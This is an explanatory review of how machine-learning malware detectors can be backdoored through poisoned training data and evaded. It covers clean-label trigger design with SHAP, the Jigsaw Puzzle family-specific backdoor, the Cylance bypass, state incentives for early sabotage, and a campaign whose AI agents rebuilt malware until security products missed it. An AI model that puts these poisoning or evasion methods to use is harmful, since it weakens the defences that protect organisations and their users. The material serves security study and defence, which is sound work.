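# Attacking machine-learning cyber defences through their training: backdoors, compromised training and poisoned data in conflict between states

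## What does it mean to attack a cyber defence through its training?

Cyber defences are the programs and services that keep malicious software (malware) and intruders out of computers and networks. Traditional antivirus products rely on signatures, strings of code or data unique to a known piece of malware, so a vendor has to analyse each new threat before its customers' machines can recognise it. Vendors have increasingly added machine learning to detect threats before anyone has analysed them. They train a classifier, a model that assigns inputs to classes, on large numbers of files whose class they already know. The classifier then labels new files, usually as "malicious" or "benign".

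A classifier's behaviour comes from its training data and the procedure that fits the model to that data. Anyone who can alter either can change that behaviour before the defender deploys the model. A state that plans its operations far ahead could use this to prepare a failure in an adversary's defence.

### Building a malware classifier

Security companies seldom publish their training data, but *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete public example. It shows the training pipeline from collected data through labelling, feature extraction and training to the deployed model.

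The files came from VirusTotal, a shared malware repository where users submit files and defenders get samples and labels. About 70 antivirus products scan the submitted files. Each day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, the team identified files that had just appeared there for the first time.

The labels came from the antivirus products. The team waited at least 90 days before it collected the final scan results, because products often miss a new file at first and catch it after an update. It labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious if five or more products without known business ties to one another flagged it. It discarded files that met neither test, along with near-duplicates. That left about 3.2 million files in six formats, nearly all of them in a set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files.

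Software then turned each file into a fixed list of numbers, called features. In this format, a Windows program gets 2,568 features, which record such things as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the entries in its headers, whether certain text patterns appear and the details of its digital signature. The software reads these from the file without running it, which makes this method, called static analysis, fast enough to check a program before it starts.

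The team trained its model with LightGBM, a program that builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The team used about 2.6 million files from the first 52 weeks for training and files from the last 12 weeks for testing.

A model of this kind gives each file a score, and the product treats files scoring above a chosen threshold as malware. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate software. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of benign files, the model caught 94.48 per cent of the malicious ones. At that rate, a computer holding 100,000 harmless files would produce 1,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues point out that many uses need a rate below 0.1 per cent. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the developers of the first EMBER model, from 2018, claimed to catch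 more than 92.99 per cent of malware at that stricter level, though on older and probably easier files.

A deployed model becomes less accurate as malware changes from what it was trained on, which researchers call concept drift. The EMBER2024 model performed well on files from the twelve weeks after its training data ended, but clearly worse on malware families absent from that data, and worse still on 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had at first missed. Vendors therefore have to collect new files and retrain, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

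Commercial pipelines work in much the same way, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* by Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), two of whom worked at the security company FireEye. Vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, mainly to cover the enormous variety of legitimate software. They get many of these files from platforms where anyone, including an attacker, can submit samples, and add a small set that they have vetted themselves. Screening the incoming files takes specialist staff and tools, and is very hard to do thoroughly because there are so many.

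Learned models do other defensive work too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, catalogues attacks on models that filter spam, spot phishing pages and detect intrusions in network traffic. Language models now assist human analysts. BlackBerry, for example, built an assistant into its Cylance security platform to sift threat data and recommend responses in plain language. The first poisoning attacks that NIST records were against cyber defences, a generator of signatures for computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008.

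### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means altering an input after training so that an untampered model misjudges it. The attacker looks for a weakness in the finished product and changes the malware to exploit it.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It does not require a break-in. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, gives the example of an attacker who wants to use a piece of malware but expects a learning antivirus program to catch it. The attacker first distributes similar but harmless code. The program may learn that code with those characteristics is safe, and then let the malware through.

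Attackers can poison a model for different purposes. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general, so that it misses more malware or raises so many false alarms that people stop trusting it. Targeted poisoning makes the model misjudge one or a few particular inputs, and the attacker has to know which ones at the time of poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. It is more flexible than targeted poisoning because the attacker can add the trigger to malware created after the model was trained.

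To use a backdoor planted through data, an attacker must get the trigger into the training data and then into the file that the model will classify. NIST observes that no other class of attack in the literature requires access at both points. Someone who writes their own malware can easily meet the second requirement, though the trigger must not stop the malware from working.

Labels are a separate obstacle. In many published attacks on image recognition, the attacker mislabels the poisoned samples, but a person who uploads a file to a malware repository does not choose its label, because antivirus products assign it. Severi and colleagues conclude that an attacker on this route has little choice but to use a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned sample is correctly labelled. Lohn's decoy meets this condition because its code is harmless, so even a perfectly accurate labeller would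 pass it into the training set as benign.

Some attacks on training involve no poisoned data. An attacker with access to the model's parameters, or to the source code of the learning algorithm and the libraries it uses, can install a backdoor directly. NIST calls tampering with the parameters "model poisoning" and names the supply chain as one place it can happen.

The difficulty of such an attack depends on box knowledge, meaning what the attacker knows of the model's design, parameters, training data and methods. A white-box attacker knows all of this, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing beyond the model's answers to queries. Most realistic cases fall in between, as when the attacker knows which features a vendor extracts but has never seen the model. White-box experiments let a defender test the worst case, but their success rates are weaker evidence of what an outsider could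 do.

### The formal definition of a backdoor

The definition that Severi and colleagues use can be put in three lines. Let F be the classifier that the vendor would have obtained from clean training and G the backdoored one. Both take a file's features x and return 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. Let T(x) be the same file with the trigger added. For an ideal backdoor:

- G(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x.
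- F(T(x)) = 1 for a malicious file x.
- G(T(x)) = 0 for the same malicious file.

The first line is the reason a backdoor is hard to notice. A vendor normally checks a new model on files held back from training, and if none of those files carries the trigger, F and G give identical answers on them. In practice G only comes close to F, and the experimenter measures how close.

The second line separates a backdoor from evasion. The clean model still catches the malware with the trigger in it, so the tampered model's failure to catch it must come from the tampering. If F(T(x)) were already 0, the attacker would have found a weakness in the clean model and would not need to poison anything.

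### The Cylance bypass of 2019

A well-known attack on a commercial product is an example of evasion. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, disclosed a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product based on a neural network. They had bought a copy and reverse-engineered it, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). They found that Cylance had whitelisted certain families of legitimate programs to avoid false alarms, and suspected that the model was biased towards anything resembling them. So they copied text strings from one of those programs, an online game, and appended them to malware.

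The product scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most benign. Adding the strings raised the WannaCry ransomware's score from −1,000 to 545. In a wider test of 384 malicious files, about 84 per cent evaded detection.

BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, disputed the scale of the problem. It wrote that this was "not a universal bypass as reported" but a technique that got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the success rate in BlackBerry's internal tests as 50 per cent and rates the effort required as low at either that rate or Skylight's. If "universal" means every file, BlackBerry was right, since some 60 of Skylight's 384 files did not get through. But NIST lists the case as a universal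 evasion attack, and in the research it describes under that name, a single alteration has to work only on most inputs. Skylight's success rate meets that standard, while BlackBerry's falls just short. BlackBerry's argument about components is weaker, because Skylight also ran the altered malware on a virtual machine with the product active, and Vice reports that the product did not stop it.

BlackBerry responded by adding controls against tampering, limiting the weight the model could give any one feature, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. At BlackBerry's request, the testing firm SE Labs then tried the same technique and some others, and the updated product caught every variation, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The CERT Coordination Center was less confident that the fix would last, because it expected the remaining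 features to still allow similar tricks.

None of this was poisoning, because Skylight put nothing into Cylance's training data. It did not change the antivirus code either, as Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. The weakness came from the vendor's own choices, and in the notation above F(T(x)) was already 0. Suppose instead that Skylight had earlier fed Cylance thousands of harmless files containing some meaningless string, and that the model had learned to trust it. The customer would still have seen malware with a certain pattern get through, but the pattern would have been a trigger and the weakness a backdoor. A poisoner can choose the flaw in advance, if the vendor trains on the poisoned files, whereas an evader has to find a flaw and hope that it survives the next retraining, which at Cylance came about every six months.

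### Measuring an attack

An invented example illustrates two measures that recur in the experiments. A vendor trains a classifier on 1,000,000 files, 5,000 of which came from an attacker. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is therefore 0.5 per cent. The attacker then adds the trigger to 200 malicious files that a clean model would catch. The poisoned model passes 180 of them as harmless, so the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model misjudges as the attacker intended, is 90 per cent.

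The vendor sees neither figure, but it can measure the false-positive rate, the share of benign files that the model wrongly flags. It tests the new model on 50,000 benign files and gets 50 false alarms, or 0.1 per cent. If a clean model would have produced 48, the result looks normal. Severi and colleagues track this rate closely because false alarms cost security companies money, and a jump would probably prompt someone to investigate.

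A small poisoning rate can mean a very large number of files. In the experiments of Severi and colleagues, 1 per cent of the training set was 6,000 files out of 600,000. Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the company trained on about a billion files, so to poison 1 per cent, an attacker would have to create about ten million files and get them all past the vendor's selection.

### Origins of the question

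Attacks on training entered the policy debate largely as a technical problem. Two reports from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tied them to competition between states. In the December 2020 primer, Lohn told policymakers that developers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning as they would ordinary software, and that resilience would most likely come from the system around the model, through redundant components and human oversight.

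A month later, in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman (2021) asked what states would do to one another once their cyber defences depended on such models. He listed possibilities including backdoors inserted through supply chains or training processes, and the poisoning of open-source malware repositories. He thought the incentive to intrude early and the difficulty of telling espionage from preparation for an attack could make cyber competition more dangerous.

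Hoffman called this "a possible worst-case scenario" and based it on two assumptions. The first was that machine learning would provide sophisticated, automated cyber defence at scale, at least for the leading powers. When he wrote, it appeared to be doing mostly narrow tasks in support of human defenders. The second was that the weaknesses researchers had demonstrated would persist in the methods then in use. He granted that both assumptions were debatable and did not estimate how likely they were to hold.

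## Why would a state sabotage a defence in advance instead of going around it?

Poisoning a classifier takes planning, and the attacker gains nothing until the vendor has trained and deployed the model. Most intruders have quicker ways in. Hoffman accepts that attackers tend to take the easiest route and will avoid a machine-learning defence altogether if they can. His argument concerns targets where attackers have no way around that defence.

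### Hoffman's case for early sabotage

To alter malware so that a model reliably misclassifies it, an attacker needs to know how the model works. With complete knowledge, the attacker can adjust the file's features until its score falls below the detection threshold, which is a fairly simple optimisation problem. Otherwise, the attacker usually has to build a substitute model, find an alteration that evades it, and hope that the same alteration evades the real one. The chance of success depends on how similar the two models are.

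Researchers who attack models from the outside generally rely on published details or large numbers of queries. Skylight, for example, could buy CylancePROTECT and take it apart. Hoffman expects a state to have less success with these methods against another leading power's most important networks. The defences there may not be on sale, and repeated probing could alert the defender. Some future defences might automatically rearrange a network to hinder an intruder, and an attacker could study those only from inside the network.

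Hoffman therefore thinks a state may have reason to break early into the systems where the defender develops the model. It could steal the training data or the trained model and use its own systems to work out how to evade the defence, with far better knowledge of how the model works. Or it could tamper with the model to create the weakness it needs.

He suggests that the development process may be easier to attack than the deployed system. Many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, and a backdoor in the original can carry over into the models built on it. An attacker could compromise an open-source project, a code repository or a contractor, and the backdoor might then reach models trained in much better guarded places. A single compromise could also give access to many targets.

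Unlike sabotage, stealing a copy of the model changes nothing in it that the defender might later find, and it shows the attacker exactly what will get through. But the copy goes out of date when the defender retrains. Sabotage is worth the extra risk mainly if the attacker cannot count on getting back in for a new copy, or can reach a supplier but never the finished model.

Hoffman presented all this as a possible worst case, which assumes that learned defences become capable and that their known weaknesses persist. He also considered what would happen if researchers made deployed models robust. Attackers would then have even more reason to sabotage development, because evasion would no longer work. If models remained easy to fool, attackers could wait until deployment, as they do now.

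### Stolen credentials and disabled updates

A recent espionage campaign shows that a state can target many organisations without tampering with anyone's training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of hackers who used the company's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group.

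The hackers mainly got in through a form of phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. They used it to take mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. In a separate intrusion, they used stolen credentials to enter the network of a North African government technology authority, took over its central account server and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. An intruder who signs in with a valid account may never need to place a malicious file on the victim's computer, and a malware classifier then has no file to classify. Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, said in SiliconANGLE's *AI vs. adversaries* (2023) that intruders use tools already on the machine because bringing their own files can give them away.

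The group also weakened the defences on machines it had already entered. Some of its malware blocked security updates so the machine would not receive vendors' new detection signatures. This is much easier than corrupting a vendor's model, but it works on one machine at a time, and only after the attacker's code has run there.

Some learned defences still work against an intruder with stolen credentials. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Alex Kantchelian of Google described a model that detects unusual access to the company's internal documents. His team trained it on records of which employees had opened which files, and used random pairings of employees and files as examples of abnormal access. The model caught the early reconnaissance of a team testing Google's security, as well as employees looking for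 documents to help a competing business. This model is closer to the kind of target Hoffman had in mind, because an outsider cannot buy a copy and an intruder who experiments on the real one risks setting off an alert.

### What plain evasion costs

Malware that does have to get past a classifier can often do so by persistence. Hoffman cites an example that Krasser gave at the same workshop. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attempts. The chance that it catches all of n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is

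1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.0066 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

Sixty-nine attempts are enough for an even chance. But according to the workshop's record, the calculation holds only if the attempts are statistically independent. Five hundred versions of the same program are likely to have a lot in common, so a model that catches the first may well catch the rest.

The formula also leaves out the consequences of failed attempts. On average, the attacker sets off 99 alarms before the first success. If the defender shuts the intruder out after ten attempts, the chance of success is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists arguments on both sides, including that attackers need only one success and that defenders can observe their own networks. An attacker who owns a copy of the product avoids the problem by testing attacks on it in private,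 as long as the copy does not send data back to the vendor.

The Russian-linked group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then placed it on disposable servers for use in live operations. People still directed the campaign, according to a report by the security company TrendAI, summarised in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them.

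The case is better evidence about signatures than about learned classifiers, because Anthropic's account of it mainly describes static detections and signatures. The account also does not include the names of any security products or the number of rebuilds a typical file needed.

In a 2025 experiment, Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank spent three months and about $1,500 training Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model, to write malware that bypasses Microsoft Defender, according to OODAloop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. The model succeeded in 8 per cent of tries. Gridinsoft's *AI-Generated Malware Bypasses Microsoft Defender 8% of the Time* takes this to mean undetected malware in about a dozen attempts, but twelve independent attempts would give only a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A state could easily make several times that many attempts.

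When evasion is this easy, an attacker has little reason to poison a product that anyone can buy. If the vendor's next update catches the malware, the attacker can rebuild it. A backdoor still has an advantage when the attacker gets only one chance, because it can work on the first attempt and with malware that nobody has written yet. It may also be the only option against a private model that the attacker cannot practise on. In the long run, easy evasion could even increase the incentive to poison, if it drives defenders from widely sold file scanners to models trained on their own networks.

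### Speed, intensity and control

Sabotaging a defence in advance is a covert operation, which has drawbacks of its own. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that an attacker who secretly exploits an adversary's systems has to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity combines how badly the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control covers both the target system and the effects produced through it. Improving one tends to worsen the others. Haste leads to mistakes, and wider access makes discovery more likely. Discovery usually ends the operation, because the victim can remove the malware and repair the weakness.

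Maschmeyer tested this on five cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that he attributes to Russian-sponsored groups. An attempt to disrupt the 2014 presidential election took about three months and failed because the hackers had overlooked the election commission's backups. An attack on the power grid in 2015 took 19 months and cut off 230,000 people for six hours. A more ambitious one in 2016 took 31 months, but engineers restored power in 75 minutes. Only NotPetya, data-destroying malware that spread by itself in 2017, had a measurable effect on Ukraine's economy. Its makers took six months but lost control of it, and it caused damage well beyond its intended targets.

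These cases come from one conflict, and Maschmeyer attributes four of them to the same Russian hacking group, so they are a narrow basis for a general rule. Healey (2022) objected that the verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Some of the slowness may also have organisational causes. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command prefers control and intensity over speed because of the intelligence culture it inherited, not because the technology requires it.

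A backdoor in a classifier is slow to prepare, because the attacker has to plant it before training and then wait for deployment. Each retraining may then weaken or remove it. Suppose a backdoor has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each retraining and the vendor retrains every six months. After two years, the chance that it still works is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Some vendors retrain far more often. Krasser told the 2019 workshop that CrowdStrike concentrated on producing a steady stream of new models automatically.

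Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how the attacker planted it. Poisoned files can keep influencing new models for as long as the vendor keeps them in the training set, though their share falls as the set grows, for example from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent when the set doubles in size. A change made directly to a model's parameters disappears if the vendor trains the next version from scratch.

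The attacker also needs to know whether the backdoor still works. If the defence is a commercial product, the attacker can easily check this in private, but can also use the product to practise ordinary evasion. If the defence is private, the only test may be to send a file carrying the trigger into the target's network. If another layer of security catches that file, the defender has a sample of the trigger and may be able to block it everywhere. It therefore makes sense for an attacker to save a backdoor for an operation important enough to justify losing it.

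Planting the backdoor in a widely shared model increases its reach but makes it harder to control. Hoffman warns that malware designed to exploit such a backdoor could spread to systems the attacker did not mean to hit, and that others could find the backdoor and use it. If organisations in the attacker's own country rely on the same model, the attacker has weakened their defences too.

### Suitable targets and attackers

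Sabotage in advance makes the most sense against a closely guarded network where stolen credentials do not get an intruder far, the defender trains its own model, and the attacker would lose its access if an attempt failed. The attacker must also be able to reach something that feeds into that model, such as a supplier, a shared pre-trained model or an outside source of data. A network isolated enough to justify the effort may have few such connections. Sabotage in advance makes little sense against an ordinary company or ministry that relies on a commercial product and whose staff fall for phishing. It is also a poor choice in a sudden crisis, unless the attacker planted the backdoor long before.

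A shared supplier is attractive to an attacker because many targets build models on its work, and the backdoor may need to survive in only a few of those models.

Few attackers can plan this way. A criminal group needs income from its intrusions and has plenty of easier victims. An intelligence service can wait years, work on several suppliers at once and accept that most of its preparations will fail. But even a state service has reason to use easier methods when they work, as the Russian-linked group did with its phishing and rebuilt malware.

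A state has more reason to sabotage a defence in advance if planting a backdoor takes almost no effort. Uploading harmless files to a public malware repository does not require a break-in, so a state could try it while keeping its other ways into a network. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how many files it takes and whether they can pass for ordinary software.

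## Can harmless-looking files plant a backdoor in a malware detector?

Antivirus products, not uploaders, decide the labels in a malware repository. To get real malware into the training data as "benign" under EMBER2024's rule, an attacker would have to hide it from about 70 products for a month, and someone who can do that has little need for a backdoor. Getting harmless files labelled "malicious" is easier. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, got antivirus products to flag legitimate Android apps by adding small malicious patterns to them. But this kind of backdoor depends on the model associating the trigger with harmless software, so a false "malicious" label does not help the attacker.

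The attacker's remaining option is to add the trigger to programs that really are harmless and submit them. If the vendor trains on enough of them, the model may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker can then put it into malware. Severi and colleagues, who call the trigger a watermark, were among the first to try this clean-label attack on malware classifiers.

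### Choosing the trigger

For a model that works on features, a trigger is a set of features with fixed values, such as a certain file size together with a certain number of web addresses in the file. The attacker has to choose the features and their values.

To choose the features, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. For any given file, SHAP credits each feature with a share of the decision. A positive value means that the feature pushed the model towards "malicious", and a negative one that it pushed towards "benign". The values add up to the model's raw score:

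score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is a constant baseline, and each of the other φ values is the contribution of one of the m features. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability that the file is malicious.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a clean model gives a malicious file a score of 3, which means a 95 per cent probability that it is malicious. A poisoned model has learned to give the trigger's features a total score of −5. If nothing else changes, adding the trigger lowers the file's score to −2 and the probability to 12 per cent, so the file gets through. An attacker therefore wants features that strongly affect the model's score. To find them, the team added up each feature's SHAP values over all the training files, ignoring plus and minus signs, and took the features with the largest totals.

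The team took the values from real files, since an arbitrary number might be impossible in a working program. One option is to choose the rarest value of each feature. Hardly any other files have it, so the model learns about that region of the data almost entirely from the poisoned files. Another is to choose fairly common values that the clean model does not treat as a strong sign of either class. Both methods pick each value separately, so after three or four features the combination usually matches no real program in the data. The model learns such a trigger easily, but the unusual combination also makes the poisoned files stand out.

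The team's "combined" method makes the trigger resemble ordinary software. It starts with the feature that points most strongly to "benign" and picks a value for it that is common among harmless files. Then it sets aside every file without that value and repeats the process on the rest. The resulting combination of values occurs in real harmless programs, often hundreds or thousands of them.

The attack works because of how training sets the decision boundary. If each file is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the boundary is the surface where the model's answer changes from benign to malicious. The poisoned files are all labelled "benign" and have identical values on the trigger's features, so they form a dense cluster along those dimensions. The model makes fewer training errors if it puts the whole region on the benign side, and malware with the trigger then falls there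 too. The cluster has more influence if it contains more files, if few other files lie nearby, or if the clean model's predictions in that region were uncertain. However, the model would have classified many of the poisoned files correctly anyway, so training on them may do little to teach it the trigger.

### Results on Windows programs

Severi and colleagues ran their main experiments on an early version of the EMBER dataset, with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious, and 2,351 features per file. They attacked a LightGBM model and a neural network. They measured success only on malware that the clean model had caught.

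When the attacker could change any feature, a trigger of eight features let 69 per cent of the malware past LightGBM with 1,500 poisoned files, or 0.25 per cent of the training set. With 6,000 poisoned files, 97 per cent got through. The model's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and its false-positive rate rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 per cent, so a vendor would have had little reason to investigate.

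The neural network was harder to fool. With 6,000 poisoned files and common, uninformative values, a trigger needed 128 features to succeed 98 per cent of the time, and a 16-feature trigger succeeded only 63 per cent of the time. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. The 16-feature trigger succeeded 79 per cent of the time with 3,000 files but only 46 per cent with 12,000, a drop the paper does not explain.

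An attacker with real files cannot change features so freely. All but 35 of the 2,351 features are hashed, meaning that software has condensed data such as the program's text strings into a fixed set of counts. Working backwards from a desired count to a change in the file is very difficult. Some of the other 35 features depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. The team was left with 17 features it could set independently in almost any Windows program. The table gives results for LightGBM.

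| What the attacker can do | Poisoned files | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change any feature (8-feature trigger) | 1,500 (0.25%) | 69% |
| Change any feature (8-feature trigger) | 6,000 (1%) | 97% |
| Change 17 features, using rare values | 6,000 (1%) | 41% |
| Change 17 features, using common but uninformative values | 6,000 (1%) | 44% |
| Change 17 features, using the combined method | 6,000 (1%) | 17% |
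| The same, with a different model and a fifth of the training data to design the trigger | 6,000 (1%) | about 11% |
| The same, with more poisoned files | 24,000 (4%) | about 40% |

Having to work with real files more than halved the success rate, and the hardest trigger to spot failed about five times in six. Such a backdoor is much less attractive for an operation that gives the attacker only one chance.

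Limiting the attacker's knowledge weakened the attack less. When the attacker could change any feature, a trigger designed on the neural network cut LightGBM's detection of the marked malware by about 82 percentage points, and designing the trigger with only a fifth of the training data made a difference of about four points. When the attacker could change only the 17 features, a trigger designed on the other model got 45 per cent of malware past LightGBM and 43 per cent past the neural network. An attacker who could only query the LightGBM model got 55 per cent past it. The paper calls this attacker slightly weaker than one with full access, but its table lists only 44 per cent for full access. Differences of about ten points between these conditions probably mean little.

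The team also checked whether the altered programs still worked. It wrote a tool to insert the trigger, applied it to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. With the trigger for LightGBM, the tool succeeded on 75 of the benign programs, and the sandbox judged all 75 benign. Two signature-based antivirus products, ESET and Norton, did not change their verdict on any altered benign file. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger inserted. Most of the tool's failures occurred because the program was already bigger than the file size set by the trigger. The test used other people's programs, but an attacker could write their own to fit the trigger.

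### Results on PDF and Android files

The same method worked on other kinds of file. Severi and colleagues tested it with a dataset of 10,000 PDFs, half of them malicious, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A trigger of 30 features succeeded 79 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1.5 per cent, or at most 150 files. At lower rates the results varied widely from run to run.

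The Android dataset contains 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps, each described by more than 545,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. To avoid breaking the apps, the team only added entries to the list of permissions and hardware that an app requests. The team designed the trigger on a substitute model that used 991 of the features, then attacked a linear classifier that used all of them. At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, 57 per cent of the malware evaded the classifier.

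### A backdoor for one malware family

A backdoor that works for any malware gives a defender many chances to find it, and anyone who learns the trigger can use it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. The researchers therefore designed a backdoor meant to work only when a file has both the trigger and the traits shared by programs in the attacker's own malware family. An intelligence service that develops its own malware would be well placed to use such a backdoor.

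To find the trigger, the attacker sorts sample files into three groups: their own malware (T), everyone else's malware (R) and benign software (B). Once they carry the trigger, the files in T should come out as benign, those in R as malicious and those in B as benign. An optimisation program looks for the trigger that minimises

λ₁·loss(T) + λ₂·loss(R) + λ₃·loss(B) + λ₄·(size of the trigger).

Each loss measures how far the model's output is from the answer the attacker wants for that group. The λs are weights. The team set λ₁ to 5 and λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, because protecting the attacker's own malware mattered more than keeping other malware out. The last term keeps the trigger small.

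The attacker needs a backdoored model to test a trigger, but also needs a trigger to make a backdoored model. The attack therefore develops the two in alternation, using the attacker's own model. In each of up to 200 rounds, a program adjusts the trigger to suit the current model, adds it to a small set of benign files and trains the model on them. The attacker then discards the model and submits the benign files. The attacker doesn't have to work out which traits the malware family shares, because the optimisation finds them from the samples.

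Yang and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that used 10,000 features, with a dataset of 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016 that included malware from 400 families. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training set, or about 100 apps. Across ten target families, the backdoor let through 74 to 98 per cent of the attacker's own malware and 9 to 66 per cent of other malware carrying the trigger, so it was highly selective for some families and hardly selective for others. It was least selective when the target family closely resembled malware in general.

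In these first tests the team changed the lists of features directly. It then built triggers from pieces of working code taken from benign apps. A piece of code that adds one feature often adds others as a side effect, and the team's software could find suitable code for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features. For the three families it examined in detail, the backdoor became somewhat weaker but also more selective:

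| Target family | Own malware that got through, features changed directly | Other malware that got through | Own malware that got through, trigger built from real code | Other malware that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |

The attack also worked when the attacker knew less, at least for some malware families. When the attacker designed the trigger using only a tenth of the training data, the success rate was 95 per cent for Mobisec, 75 per cent for Leadbolt and 49 per cent for Tencentprotect. When the attacker designed it using a network of a different size, the success rate was still 90 per cent or more. In another test, the defender already had about two thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious, and the backdoor still worked at least 88 per cent of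 the time. This matters for a state attacker because defenders are likely to have older versions of its malware.

A selective backdoor is harder to notice because most of the obvious tests give normal results. The backdoored model is as accurate as a clean model on ordinary files, and it correctly labels benign files that contain the trigger. If a defender adds the trigger to some malware, the model will still catch much of it unless the malware comes from the family the backdoor is meant to protect. Yang and colleagues tested a program trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.92 against the combined method of Severi and colleagues, but only 0.52 to 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle.

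Selectivity may not fully explain this gap. The trigger for one malware family, Cussul, also let through 66 per cent of other malware, and the detection program still missed the backdoor. Jigsaw Puzzle's lower poisoning rate (at most 0.2 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the test of the older attack) or its much wider choice of features could have made the backdoor harder to find.

### Later tests of both attacks

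*PBP* (2024), a study by other researchers of how to remove backdoors from malware classifiers, reproduced both attacks. It used EMBER for the attack of Severi and colleagues and Android malware for Jigsaw Puzzle. In the Jigsaw Puzzle test, the protected family was Kuguo, the largest in the dataset with 2,845 samples, and the study changed features directly.

The attack was less successful on newer data. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested three methods from the original attack for choosing trigger values, using LightGBM models. They poisoned 1 per cent of the training set and used only features that an attacker could plausibly edit. On the 2018 edition of EMBER, with 1,200 poisoned files out of 120,000, the success rate was between 47 and 78 per cent. On 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, with 2,080 poisoned files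 out of 208,000, it was 7 to 16 per cent. The paper does not explain the drop. The model trained on the newer data may already have been better at recognising ordinary benign files, so learning the trigger would have helped it less.

In those tests the team picked the benign files at random. When it instead put the trigger into benign files that resembled malware, the success rate rose to between 87 and 99 per cent on the older data and between 72 and 99 per cent on the newer. These files are close to the decision boundary, where the other features are weak evidence that a file is harmless, so the model relies more on the trigger. A simple outlier filter also caught the triggers with the rarest values most easily. But one of the team's own methods reached 99 per cent success on the newer data, and the filter caught only about a tenth of its poisoned files.

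Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, went further and made benign files look like malware. They targeted two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, so the attacker does not need to know a feature list. They imitated a vendor's update by fine-tuning each network on 32,000 programs, 320 of which they had poisoned. A plain trigger of 96 random bytes had an average success rate of only 5 per cent on one network and 10 per cent on the other. Raising the poisoning rate from 1 to 10 per cent increased success to only about 30 per cent.

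The team then added bytes to unused parts of each benign program until the network scored it as probably malicious, and inserted the trigger afterwards. Since the program was still labelled "benign", the network could fit that label most easily by relying on the trigger. With 320 poisoned files, average success on the first network, MalConv, rose to between 65 and 73 per cent, depending on where the team put the extra bytes. On the second, a later version of MalConv, it was still only 14 per cent. With better triggers from earlier research, success on MalConv rose to between 89 and 96 per cent.

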